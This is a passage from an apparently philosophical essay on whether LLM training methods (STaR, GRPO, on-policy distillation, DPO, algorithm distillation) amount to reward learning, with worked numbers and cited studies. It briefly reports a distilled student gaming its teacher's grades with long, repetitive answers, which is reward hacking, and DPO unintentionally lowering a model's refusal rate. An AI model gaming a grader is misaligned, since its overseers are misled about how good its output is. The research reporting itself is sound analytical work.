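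The factor of four is eight attempts divided by two successes, so it varies from problem to problem. It is 8 with one success and 1 with eight. If training averages within each problem, hard problems therefore count for more than they would under the plain reward. Davis and Recht show that this kind of training approximately maximises the logarithm of the chance of success, and pretraining differs from a reward of 1 or 0 in the same way. If the engineer instead pools all the kept solutions, the factor is the same for every problem, but easy problems supply most of the solutions. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out this bias towards easy prompts.

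Filtered self-training passes the tests that training on the dry cleaner's answers failed. The checker scores each solution as right or wrong but supplies none of the reasoning that the model trains on. If the model had reached the right number by another route, training would have strengthened that route instead. The credit and representation tests give the same results as for RLHF, because the whole solution gets credit and a separate program does the checking. So if RLHF involves reward, filtered self-training does too.

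The conclusion weakens as the number of acceptable answers shrinks. Davis and Recht describe an impractical way to do ordinary supervised learning. The model keeps writing answers until one matches the example exactly, and training then strengthens that answer. On average this gives the usual supervised update. The checker still only passes or fails each answer, but the model learns the same sentence whatever it tries first. Filtered self-training depends on the model's behaviour only to the extent that the checker accepts different answers, as it does when many different arguments lead to the number 42.

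The best-known early example is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model with six billion weights write out its reasoning for each question, then trained it only on the reasoning that led to the right answer. They described the procedure as an approximation to a policy gradient. On a test of everyday knowledge, their model scored 72.5 per cent, almost as high as a model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned to give answers directly.

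STaR's use of hints complicates its status as reward learning. Training only on the model's successes stalled, because questions that it kept getting wrong contributed nothing. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt and asked the model for an argument that led to it. For example, one question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint was "grocery cart". They then trained the model on its argument with the hint removed, as though it had found the answer by itself. Although the model wrote the argument, the answer was given to it as an instruction.

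The other detail concerns whose behaviour training strengthens. After each round, STaR retrained the original model on the newest collection of reasoning. From the second round on, a version of it trained in the previous round had written that reasoning, so strictly speaking the original model was no longer learning from its own attempts. It would be odd if restarting from the original model, which was done to avoid overfitting, decided whether the final model had learned from reward.

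### What the wrong answers could have taught

Deleting the six wrong solutions means that training doesn't make any particular mistake less likely than the others. GRPO keeps the wrong solutions and pushes the model away from all six. With two successes in eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct solution a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

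When all eight solutions are wrong, neither method changes the model. When all eight are right, GRPO still changes nothing, because no solution did better than the average, but filtered training pushes the model towards the eight solutions it happened to write. Over many rounds, this can make its answers less varied. A commenter on gwern's post expects repeated training on a model's own samples to make it better and more goal-directed but less varied.

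In practice, training on wrong answers seems to matter less than one might expect. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on correct solutions was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They concluded that researchers still lack a principled way to learn from wrong answers.

The difference matters more for the reward theory than these results suggest. Unlike an animal's dopamine cells, filtered training responds to every success, however predictable, and makes no change after a failure, so it has a reward but no reward prediction error. Arpaly and Schroeder could perhaps accept a signal that only strengthens behaviour, since it still does so because of a good outcome. On Pober's view, which identifies desire with expected reward, nothing in the training would count as desire.

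### A teacher that grades the student

In 2025 another kind of distillation became popular, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher judges them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older kind to watching a grandmaster play, which shows excellent moves in positions that a beginner will rarely reach. The new kind is more like having a teacher grade each of your moves from "blunder" to "brilliant". *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the same reason for using it, that fixed demonstrations don't match the situations a model meets in use. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used it.

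The grade for a word is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that word to the student's. Suppose a student model has written "She spilled red" and gives "wine" a probability of 0.7 as the next word, "paint" 0.2 and "ink" 0.1, while the teacher, given the same text, gives them 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6. If the student writes "wine", the grade is −0.69 and training makes "wine" less likely. If it writes "ink", the grade is +1.79 and "ink" becomes more likely.

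This looks like a reward, but the teacher's three probabilities could equally serve as a target. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes both ways of computing the update. One samples a single word and uses its grade. The other compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which takes more computation. In the example, the full comparison lowers the scores of "wine" by 0.08 and "paint" by 0.16 and raises the score of "ink" by 0.24, and the single-word updates average out to the same numbers. Under the full comparison, the word the student writes next doesn't affect the update at that point. The student's behaviour matters only because its earlier words determined which sentence the teacher is correcting.

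Two results from 2026 favour the view that the teacher is rewarding the student. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, kept only the sign of the teacher's grade for each word. A word got +1 if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and −1 if lower. One student with four billion weights averaged 42.0 on six mathematics tests before this training. It reached 65.1 with the signs alone and 64.1 with the full grades, and its teacher scored 66.0. Rewarding only the words to which the teacher gave at least 2.2 times the student's probability, fewer than 1.5 per cent of all words, gave 64.5. So the student didn't need the teacher's target probabilities. Lin and colleagues explain that the student keeps returning to similar situations, so if one push takes it too far, the sign reverses the next time.

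In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models learn to do anything they couldn't already do. After training, one student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent. But the untrained student, allowed up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, could also solve every problem that the trained one had validly solved. The audit found that the untrained student could solve 73 problems and the trained one solved 65, though the untrained student had extra attempts at some of them. Strengthening what a learner already does sometimes is typical of reinforcement, whereas supervised examples can add behaviour that the learner never shows.

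After training, 99.4 per cent of another student's answers in the same experiments ran to the maximum length, and 38 per cent repeated themselves badly. Only 2.1 per cent of its teacher's own answers ran to the maximum length, and none repeated themselves badly. Even before training, the teacher graded the student's long, repetitive answers higher than its other ones, perhaps because it rates further repetition as likely once a text has begun to repeat itself. The student learned to produce what its teacher graded highly, as models trained against a faulty reward model do, whereas imitation would have made it more like its teacher. When Cui and colleagues left out answers that reached the maximum length, average accuracy rose by about three points.

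On-policy distillation does less well on the credit test, at least if the test requires credit across several steps. The teacher grades each word immediately, and nothing later in the answer changes that grade. If an early mistake ruins a proof, the teacher has to recognise the mistake when the student makes it. Butlin would probably not count the student as an agent on this basis, because its training doesn't promote success over whole answers.

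*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a variant called privileged self-distillation, in which the teacher is a version of the student that sees the reference solution as well as the question. This brings the model closer to judging its own work, but the judging copy is still a separate run of the network, and a training program applies its judgments.

The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | What someone or something scores | Who or what gives the score | Does the model's own behaviour affect the signal? |
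|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on people's answers | Nothing, or the people's answers when choosing examples | Developers or raters | No |
| Copying a teacher's stored answers | Nothing during the student's training | No one | No |
| Reward-weighted regression on existing text | Each piece of text | A scoring program | No |
| Return-conditioned model | Each recorded game | The game | Only if the model goes on to play |
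| STaR | The final answer to each question | A check against the known answer | Yes, except for the hints |
| On-policy distillation | Each word the student writes | The teacher model | Yes, but with the full comparison only through its earlier words |

### Can a model inherit a reward?

The older kind of distillation fails the tests for reward learning, but reward still helped to produce the student's behaviour. Suppose raters liked answers that began by sympathising with the user, so RLHF made a teacher sympathetic, and a student then copied the teacher's answers. A full explanation of why the student sympathises has to include the raters' scores. The same is true when people write the example answers. The dry cleaner recommends blotting because it gave him clean tablecloths and satisfied customers, which were rewards for him.

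The case for inheritance draws on an idea from the philosophy of biology. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts still exist only because pumping blood helped their owners survive. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, extends this idea to learning, which also preserves whatever has the right effects. One could extend it further, to copying. The student's sympathy exists because sympathy earned the teacher rewards, so earning rewards might be its purpose in the student too. Inheritance is not suspicious in itself, since a baby inherits its liking for sugar from ancestors for whom sweet things were good food.

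The baby, however, inherits a reward system. Tasting sugar triggers its own learning signal, and if sugar began to make it ill, its liking for sugar could change. The copying student inherits only the behaviour that someone else's reward system produced. It is like a cook who has lost his sense of taste and follows his grandmother's recipes exactly. He adds 12 grams of salt because she liked salty soup, and he would add a different amount if her tastes had been different. But he doesn't want the soup to be salty, at least not for the reason she did, and he couldn't taste the mistake if the recipe had been misprinted.

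This objection is decisive if the reward theory is right, because on that theory a creature desires the things that would now produce a learning signal in it. A past reward in another creature can explain a habit without making it a desire. Butlin reaches a similar conclusion about agency, because he holds that instrumental value matters in supervised learning only through where the data came from.

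If desires could be inherited through copying, base models would also have far too many of them. People wrote most of their training text, and reward shaped the habits of all those people. A base model would then inherit both the creditor's wish to be paid and the debtor's wish to keep the money. A defender could reply that only a consistent source passes on a desire, so a student copying one teacher would inherit what a base model can't. But consistency makes a habit easier to copy without turning it into a desire, even for the tasteless cook, who has only one grandmother to copy.

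On-policy distillation is a better candidate for reward learning, because the reward-trained teacher responds to what the student does. A father who learned to say thank you through his parents' approval may later smile when his daughter says it. His smile is a new reward that depends on her behaviour, and through it his early rewards influence her too. She could have learned the same manners from his old letters without any reward. In two of the set-ups that Cui and colleagues studied, the teacher was produced by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting model, so the teacher's grades pass on the changes that reinforcement learning made.

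But a smile rewards the daughter only if her brain responds to it. In on-policy distillation, the training program uses the teacher's grade to change the student's weights directly. The student learns from reward in the same sense as a model trained with RLHF, and it has the same problem with the representation test.

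## Is there a reward in direct preference optimization?

DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of answers with an ordinary classification loss. It has no grader, unlike on-policy distillation, where a teacher model grades every word the student writes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The paper derives the loss from the objective of RLHF, so a reward appears in the derivation. Whether training also involves a reward is a separate question.

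### From a reward to a loss

RLHF doesn't simply maximise reward. A model trained that way might settle on one high-scoring answer, or drift into odd text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

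β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability for it, averaged over the answers the model writes.

Suppose the only possible answers to a question about a wine stain are "blot" and "rub". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the reward is 1 for "blot" and 0 for "rub", and β is 1. A model that kept these probabilities would score 0.2. A model that always answered "blot" would get the full reward of 1, minus a penalty of 1.61 for departing from the reference model, so it would score −0.61. The highest-scoring model answers "blot" about 40 per cent of the time and scores 0.295.

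There is a formula for the best compromise:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π*(y) is the best model's probability for answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, r(y) is the reward, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Blot" gets 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and "rub" gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Their total, Z, is 1.344, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.405 and 0.595. If β were 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the penalty would be so weak that the best model would answer "blot" more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

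With real answers nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. RLHF avoids the problem by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula round, to express the reward through the probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

For "blot" this gives 0.705 + 0.295 = 1, and for "rub" it gives −0.295 + 0.295 = 0, the rewards we started with. The last term depends on the prompt but is the same for both answers.

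The next step uses the rule by which RLHF's reward models turn scores into predicted choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Because the rule depends only on the gap between two answers' rewards, the term with Z cancels. What remains contains only the two models' probabilities for two particular answers, and a computer can calculate those easily. Developers can then skip the reward model and choose the language model's weights so that the formula predicts the raters' actual choices. The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the rater made:

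loss = −log σ(β log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse)))

σ is the logistic function, and the quantity β log(π/π_ref) for an answer is its *implicit reward*.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the model is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the better answer and 2.7 times as likely to write the worse one. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2 and 1, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives a probability of σ(0.1) = 0.525 that a rater would prefer the better answer, and the loss is 0.644. Training then raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, each with a weight of 0.475 × β.

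The weight of 0.475 is the right answer, 1, minus the forecast, 0.525. This is the same subtraction as in pretraining, except that the forecast is now about which of two answers a rater chose. The DPO loss is binary cross-entropy, the two-option version of the next-token loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also presents DPO as a consequence of RLHF's penalised objective, so the derivation has become standard.

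### What the implicit reward does during training

DPO starts with the model identical to the reference model, so every ratio of their probabilities is 1, its logarithm is 0, and every answer has an implicit reward of 0. The forecast for each pair is 0.5, the loss is 0.693, and the weight of the update is 0.5. The first update therefore changes the model even though the implicit rewards are all the same.

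The direction of this change comes from the rater. If she had preferred the other answer, the first update would have been exactly reversed, even though the implicit rewards would still have been zero. Later in training, with implicit rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, preferring the other answer would still have pushed the other way, with a weight of 0.525. Implicit rewards affect how strongly training pushes but never determine which answer it strengthens.

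The implicit rewards in DPO affect training in the opposite way to the reward in RLHF. RLHF pushes an answer up harder the higher it scores, while DPO pushes more weakly the further the better answer's implicit reward is above the other's. Once the gap reaches 5, the weight on the pair's gradient is only 0.007.

A quantity that reduces learning as it grows behaves more like an expected reward. Schultz's monkeys stopped producing a dopamine response to the juice once they expected it, and DPO stops learning from a pair once the model's prediction matches the rater's choice. In this respect DPO is closer to an animal's reward learning than filtered self-training is. The subtraction is also useful, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the model degenerate.

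An animal's expectation of reward is separate from its tendency to act. Homer could have expected the chocolate bar to be delicious and left it in its wrapper because he was on a diet. In DPO, the implicit reward of an answer measures how much likelier the model has become to write it, so the "expectation" can't rise while the tendency stays the same. A follower of Pober, who identifies desire with expected reward, might welcome this implicit reward, but it is more like the strength of a habit, which the tail of the mouse striatum seems to track without regard to value.

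*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that the implicit reward has an advantage over separate reward models because it "remains inherently aligned with the policy". This saves work, but a reward that always agrees with the policy can't correct it. The implicit reward scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the reference model is, so it gives the policy no reason to change.

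### "Secretly a reward model"

The subtitle is based on a proof by Rafailov and colleagues. They showed that for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some language model, compared with the reference model, has implicit rewards that match it except for a term that depends only on the prompt. That term makes no difference, because adding the same amount, say 5, to the reward of both "blot" and "rub" changes neither a rater's predicted choice nor the best policy. So in the ideal case, with perfect data and perfect training, DPO and RLHF produce the same model.

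The paper's experiments, on models with up to 6 billion weights, suggested that DPO did at least as well in practice as RLHF with PPO. For Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to one written by a person about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. Human judges who compared summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time.

The shared end point doesn't settle whether DPO involves reward, because the reward theory is about what causes the learning. An engineer could produce the same model by typing in the finished weights by hand, and nobody would call the typing a reward.

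The algebra also applies to supervised fine-tuning. Suppose we fine-tune the stain model on the dry cleaner's answers, and the probability of "blot" rises from 0.2 to 0.405. With β at 1, the formula gives "blot" an implicit reward of 0.705 and "rub" one of −0.295. The fine-tuned model is then the best policy for that reward under RLHF's penalty, though nobody scored anything and the dry cleaner never compared two answers. We could do the same with a base model before and after a month of training on cookery books. Any two models that give some probability to every answer define an implicit reward for which the second model is the best policy under that penalty. So an implicit reward can't show that a model learned from reward.

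The subtitle does justify using a DPO-trained model, together with its reference model, to score answers much as a reward model does. The paper's sample code also calculates a quantity named "rewards" for engineers to look at, but it returns this separately from the loss and blocks gradients from passing through it.

Comparisons also don't show whether a person wants either option, which matters to a theory of desire. A thirsty woman may prefer tea to coffee, and so may a woman with a stomach bug who wants neither. A method that learns only from rankings can't distinguish them. DPO's implicit rewards are relative by construction and can't all be positive, because a model that becomes likelier to write one answer has to become less likely to write another. RLHF reward models usually have a similar limitation, because they learn from the same kind of comparisons, and engineers often shift their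 scores to average zero.

### Is the rater's verdict a late reward?

If there is a reward in DPO, then, it is more likely to be the rater's verdict than the implicit reward. But there is some reason to deny that a verdict is a reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces rewards and preferences to separate traditions. The mathematics of reward assumes that a given action in a given situation always returns the same value, but human preferences are unstable. Some economists doubt that preferences can be measured, since people have preferences about their own preferences, and a few have argued that preferences don't exist. On this view, a ranking is not itself a reward. The reward model in RLHF turns rankings into rewards, and DPO has no step that does this.

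But a verdict can work as a reward without being converted first. Suppose the model has just written both answers, and we give the preferred one a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. A policy gradient that subtracts the average reward of 0.5, as GRPO does, raises the probability of the preferred answer with a weight of 0.5 and lowers that of the other with the same weight. The first DPO update on this pair also uses a weight of 0.5 for each answer, so it points in the same direction. The first step of DPO on a model's own answers is therefore a step of reinforcement learning, with the rater's verdict as the reward.

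In the DPO recipe that Rafailov and colleagues give, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt, people compare them, and training follows, perhaps weeks later. This delay seems harmless. Long delays are hard for an animal because its brain has to work out which behaviour led to the outcome, whereas a training program has the whole text on file. And since the model that starts DPO is identical to the one that wrote the answers, the raters judged its own behaviour. If it had written "salt it" instead of "rub it", the rater would have judged "salt it", so the signal passes the dependence test.

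It passes only at the start, however, because the answers stay fixed while the model changes. Later updates are based on what an earlier version wrote, so they hardly reward the model for how it writes now.

In practice, DPO often trains a model on answers that other models wrote. The paper's dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of answers from an unidentified language model. Its summarization experiment used summaries from a similar but different model. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, contains answers from several models, and GPT-4 chose the better ones. The labels in such data would be the same whatever the model being trained would have written.

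Direct preference optimization (DPO) is like a pupil reading two classmates' essays with a note from the teacher about which is better. She may learn a lot, but the teacher hasn't graded her. If she wants the teacher's approval, thinking about it might trigger her own learning signal, and that would be a reward. A DPO training program has nothing that corresponds to this desire.

Rafailov and colleagues reduced the mismatch in the dialogue experiment by first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers. This made the answers more like what the model might write, but the dependence test has to be based on what the model actually did. A defender could argue that the fine-tuning makes the answers the model's own, because a language model gives some probability to every text, so the difference between writing an answer and being able to write it is one of degree. But by that argument, a base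 model is also the author of every novel it trains on, since it gave each sentence some probability.

DPO does about as well as RLHF on the other tests. The label passes the scoring test because it ranks two answers without revealing the best one. For example, it may rank blotting a stain above rubbing it when the right advice was to use salt. On representation, DPO has the same problem as RLHF. The two methods assign credit a little differently. If two answers begin with the same twenty words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel exactly, and DPO changes only what comes after the answers diverge. After that point, every token in the preferred answer gets credit, whether it is good or bad. In RLHF with PPO, a value model spreads the single score for an answer over its individual tokens, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

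### Pairs of fresh answers

Several methods lie between ordinary DPO and RLHF. In online DPO, the model keeps writing new pairs of answers during training, something ranks them, and the model trains on the ranked pairs with the DPO loss. Iterated DPO does the same in rounds. In the version that Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested, a model first goes through ordinary DPO, then writes eight answers to each of a set of new prompts. A scorer rates the answers, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt form a new pair. The model trains on these pairs before the next round.

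If the scorer is a separate reward model, this is reward learning in the same sense as RLHF and differs only in the update formula. The scores depend on what the model being trained has recently written, and they determine which answers training strengthens.

Lin and colleagues also tried scoring answers with the implicit reward, calculated from the model's log-probabilities after its first round of DPO. In ordinary DPO the implicit reward affects only the size of an update, but here it determines the direction, because changing it would change which answer counts as the better one. In this set-up the subtitle is literally true. The reward also comes partly from the network that writes the answers, or at least from an earlier version of it, which is a little closer to what Schroeder's definition requires. But the training program still makes the comparison.

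The results were modest. The researchers started from a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion weights and compared its answers with GPT-4's. The figures are the percentage of comparisons the small model won, adjusted for length.

| Stage of training | Separate reward model picks the pairs | Implicit reward picks the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| After ordinary DPO | 10.1 | 10.1 |
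| After one further round | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| After two further rounds | 13.9 | 11.1 |

The implicit reward added about one point, and the separate reward model added nearly four. One would expect roughly this if the implicit reward agrees with the policy by construction. It is highest for the answers that the first round already made more likely, so further rounds mostly push the model in the same direction.

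The versions of DPO therefore differ on the dependence test, though the loss is the same in all of them.

| Version | Who wrote the answers? | What decides which answer is better? | Does the model's own behaviour affect the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on borrowed pairs | Other models or people | A rater | No |
| Ordinary DPO on the model's own pairs | The model before DPO | A rater | Only its behaviour before training |
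| Online or iterated DPO with a reward model | The current or a recent version | The reward model | Yes |
| Iterated DPO with implicit reward | A recent version | An earlier version's implicit reward | Yes |

### How well does the implicit reward rank answers?

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, by Lin and colleagues, mainly examines how well the implicit reward recognises better answers. They trained separate reward models and DPO models on the same pairs, using three starting models with 2 to 7 billion weights and three preference datasets, then measured how often each picked the preferred answer in pairs it had not seen.

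The separate reward model and the implicit reward did about equally well when the new pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. On pairs from other collections, the separate reward model did better in more than 90 per cent of the comparisons. For example, both versions of the 2-billion-weight Gemma picked the preferred answer 70.8 per cent of the time on the collection they had trained on, Anthropic's pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. On five other collections, the reward model averaged 64.1 per cent and the implicit reward 59.7, where guessing would give 50. Across all the settings, the gap averaged 3 points and reached 7. The implicit reward sometimes did better, as on RewardBench, a separate set of tests, where it scored 60.1 against 56.3 when the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

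Lin and colleagues favour the explanation that the implicit reward must be computed from the same probabilities that generate the text. Writing a good answer is probably harder than recognising one, which is all a reward model has to do.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked more directly whether a trained model gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. They think this matters more in practice than the implicit reward, since users get text drawn from the model's probabilities. Most of the models they tested, including some trained with RLHF, ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models ranked only 40 to 42 per cent correctly. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total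 by another number below 1. Adjusting for length raised the four models' figures to 53 or 54 per cent.

Perfect training would have done far better. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, which is the same for DPO and RLHF. Suppose the reference model is ten times as likely to write the worse answer as the better one, 60 per cent of raters prefer the better one, and β is 0.1. The ideal model multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by (0.6/0.4) to the power of 10, about 58, so it is nearly six times as likely to write the better answer. By this formula, the four models' typical ideal scores were between 93 and 99 per cent before any adjustment for length.

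In practice, training stops long before the ideal point. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion weights, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the model began to overfit. It mostly widened the gap in pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. This is because flipping a ranking can require a large fall in the loss. If the worse answer starts out about 22,000 times as likely as the better one, which isn't extreme for answers that run to hundreds of tokens, the loss for that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313 before the ranking flips.

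A model's implicit rewards and its output probabilities can therefore rank the same two answers differently. Suppose DPO raises the probability of the better answer from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers that of the worse one from 0.010 to 0.008. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.07 for the better answer and −0.02 for the worse one, but the model is still four times as likely to write the worse one. Someone who holds the action theory of desire would judge what the model wants by what it writes, whereas someone who identified its desires with its implicit rewards would have to say that it wants to write the better answer and usually doesn't.

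The implicit reward is a poor guide to what anyone wants, so this need not be weakness of will. It measures only how far training has moved the model from the reference model. If the reference model already gave some answer 99 per cent of the time, that answer's implicit reward could never rise above 0.001, however much raters liked it. Treating the reward as a measure of desire would then imply that the model hardly wanted to give an answer people had always praised.

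### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between two answers, and it can do so while making both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and demonstrate it in a very simple case. A prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with a single token indicating whether it agrees. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred token with supervised training, then trained it with DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

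| Model | Trained to prefer | Before | After its largest fall | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the model still agrees in other spellings. In the other rows, some of the lost probability went to replies that contradict the preferred one.

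Razin and colleagues traced the effect to how a model represents each token as a list of numbers. A token's score depends on how well its list matches the model's internal state at that point. In a made-up example with lists of two numbers, "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (3, 1). DPO pushes the state towards "No" and away from "Never", along the difference between their lists, (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the state changes the score of "No" by −2 + 1 = −1, of "Never" by −3, and of "Yes" by 3 + 1 = +4. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 2, as the loss requires, but the model is now more likely to answer "Yes". This happens because taking the difference cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, their negativity. The danger is greater when the preferred and rejected answers are more alike.

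The same thing happened with longer answers. DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Leaving out the training pairs whose answers were most similar, as measured from the model's internal states, prevented the drop.

These results count against treating DPO on fixed pairs as reward learning. A reward signal is supposed to strengthen whatever led to a good outcome, but in the "No" and "Never" case the rater approved of "No" and training made it rarer. The implicit reward would also rank the answers wrongly. With β at 0.1, the fall in the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 gives it an implicit reward of about −0.44, while "Yes", which no rater had judged, gets a positive one.

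A defender can fairly reply that rewards also have side effects. All the weights in a network are shared, so strengthening one answer may strengthen others, and a dog that gets biscuits for sitting may start to lie down more. But the dog gets no biscuit for lying down, so the mistake corrects itself. Similarly, in online training the model would soon write "Yes" and get a bad score for it. DPO on fixed pairs doesn't sample the model's answers during training, so the "Yes" is never scored or corrected.

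### The same judgements, used in two ways

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured the effect of training on newly written answers. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online version used the same loss, but the model wrote new answers throughout training and a learned preference model ranked them. The preference model was trained on the same fixed pairs, so both versions started with the same human judgements.

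The researchers compared the online and offline versions on four tasks, including summarising and giving helpful answers, with a stronger preference model in place of human judges. Any method can raise its score for a while by moving the model further from the reference model it started as, so they compared models at equal distances from that reference. Online training generally did better at the same distance, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. In both versions, quality rose and then fell as training went on, the usual pattern when a system optimises an imperfect measure.

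Tang and colleagues' tests gave little support to the idea that offline training did worse than online training because the fixed pairs covered too few kinds of answer or contained answers that were too poor. Larger models didn't close the gap either. The offline version did improve when it was trained on pairs close to what the model would have written at the start, which imitates the beginning of online training. The offline models were also better than the online ones at picking the preferred answer in a pair, yet wrote worse answers. Chen and colleagues saw something similar within a single DPO run. Early on, the model's ranking of answers and the quality of its writing improved together, but later the ranking kept improving while the writing got worse.

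We would expect this if DPO on borrowed pairs mainly teaches a model to judge, and only indirectly to write. The pupil with her classmates' essays might likewise become a good marker before she becomes a good essayist. Both versions had the same human judgements, so the difference in results has to come from whether the judgements apply to what the model is doing now. The dependence test draws the same distinction, though better results don't prove that there is a reward.

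These experiments date from 2024, and Tang and colleagues caution that they didn't use the most advanced models of the time. But later practice is consistent with their results. Rufus-Air's developers chose reinforcement learning over DPO, and Olmo 3's developers added reinforcement learning after DPO.

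## Can a model trained without reward acquire a reward system of its own?

Prediction loss and DPO labels act on a model from outside, while developers are still changing its weights. How the finished network works when it runs is a separate question. Natural selection gives individual animals no learning signal, but it produced animals with dopamine cells, which help them learn from reward. Training on prediction might likewise produce a network that learns from reward as it runs.

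A model whose weights are fixed can still learn in a limited sense, because everything in its prompt affects what it computes next. Suppose a base model is given a diary of attempts to clean a tablecloth, each scored out of ten. If salt scored 2 and blotting scored 8, the model may well suggest blotting next. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, or *in-context reinforcement learning* when the scores are for things the model itself has just tried.

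### Copying a learner instead of an expert

Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind produced this ability on purpose in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They took a kind of task with many versions, such as finding an invisible spot in a dark room, where the spot's location changes between versions. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each version separately and saved all the learner's observations, actions and rewards, from its poor first attempts to its best ones.

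Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the learner's next action from the record so far. The loss is the same as in pretraining, with actions in place of words, so whatever the learner did counts as the right answer, even if it was a bad choice. Finally, they froze the weights and gave the transformer new versions of the task, starting with an empty record. After each action, the result was added to the record, and the transformer used the updated record to choose its next action.

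The transformer improved with practice because it had learned to predict the actions of learners that were improving. In each record, the learner's next action usually comes from a slightly better policy than its earlier ones. To predict that action well, the transformer has to infer from the rewards so far how a learner would improve.

One test used ten slot machine levers. In the training records, the rewards were under odd-numbered levers 95 per cent of the time, and in the test they were under even-numbered ones 95 per cent of the time. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, which it could not have done by only memorising which levers tended to give rewards. In another task, it had to find an invisible key in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door appeared in training, yet its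 performance came close to the best possible. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional water maze from images alone.

In the dark rooms, the transformer eventually did as well as RL², a method that uses reward to train a network to learn quickly in new tasks. In the water maze, it came within 13 per cent of RL². It also needed less practice than the algorithms it had copied, though those algorithms ended up slightly better.

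Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer in the same way on records of experts only, and in most tasks it failed to learn. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its record doesn't show how to find a goal in an unfamiliar room. When the researchers started both transformers off with the record of a half-competent player, the one trained on experts played at about that player's level, while the one trained on learners improved until it was close to perfect. The records included rewards in both cases and the loss was the same, so the difference came from whether the records showed anyone learning. The transformer trained on learners became a near-optimal learner only when its context was long enough to hold two to four whole attempts.

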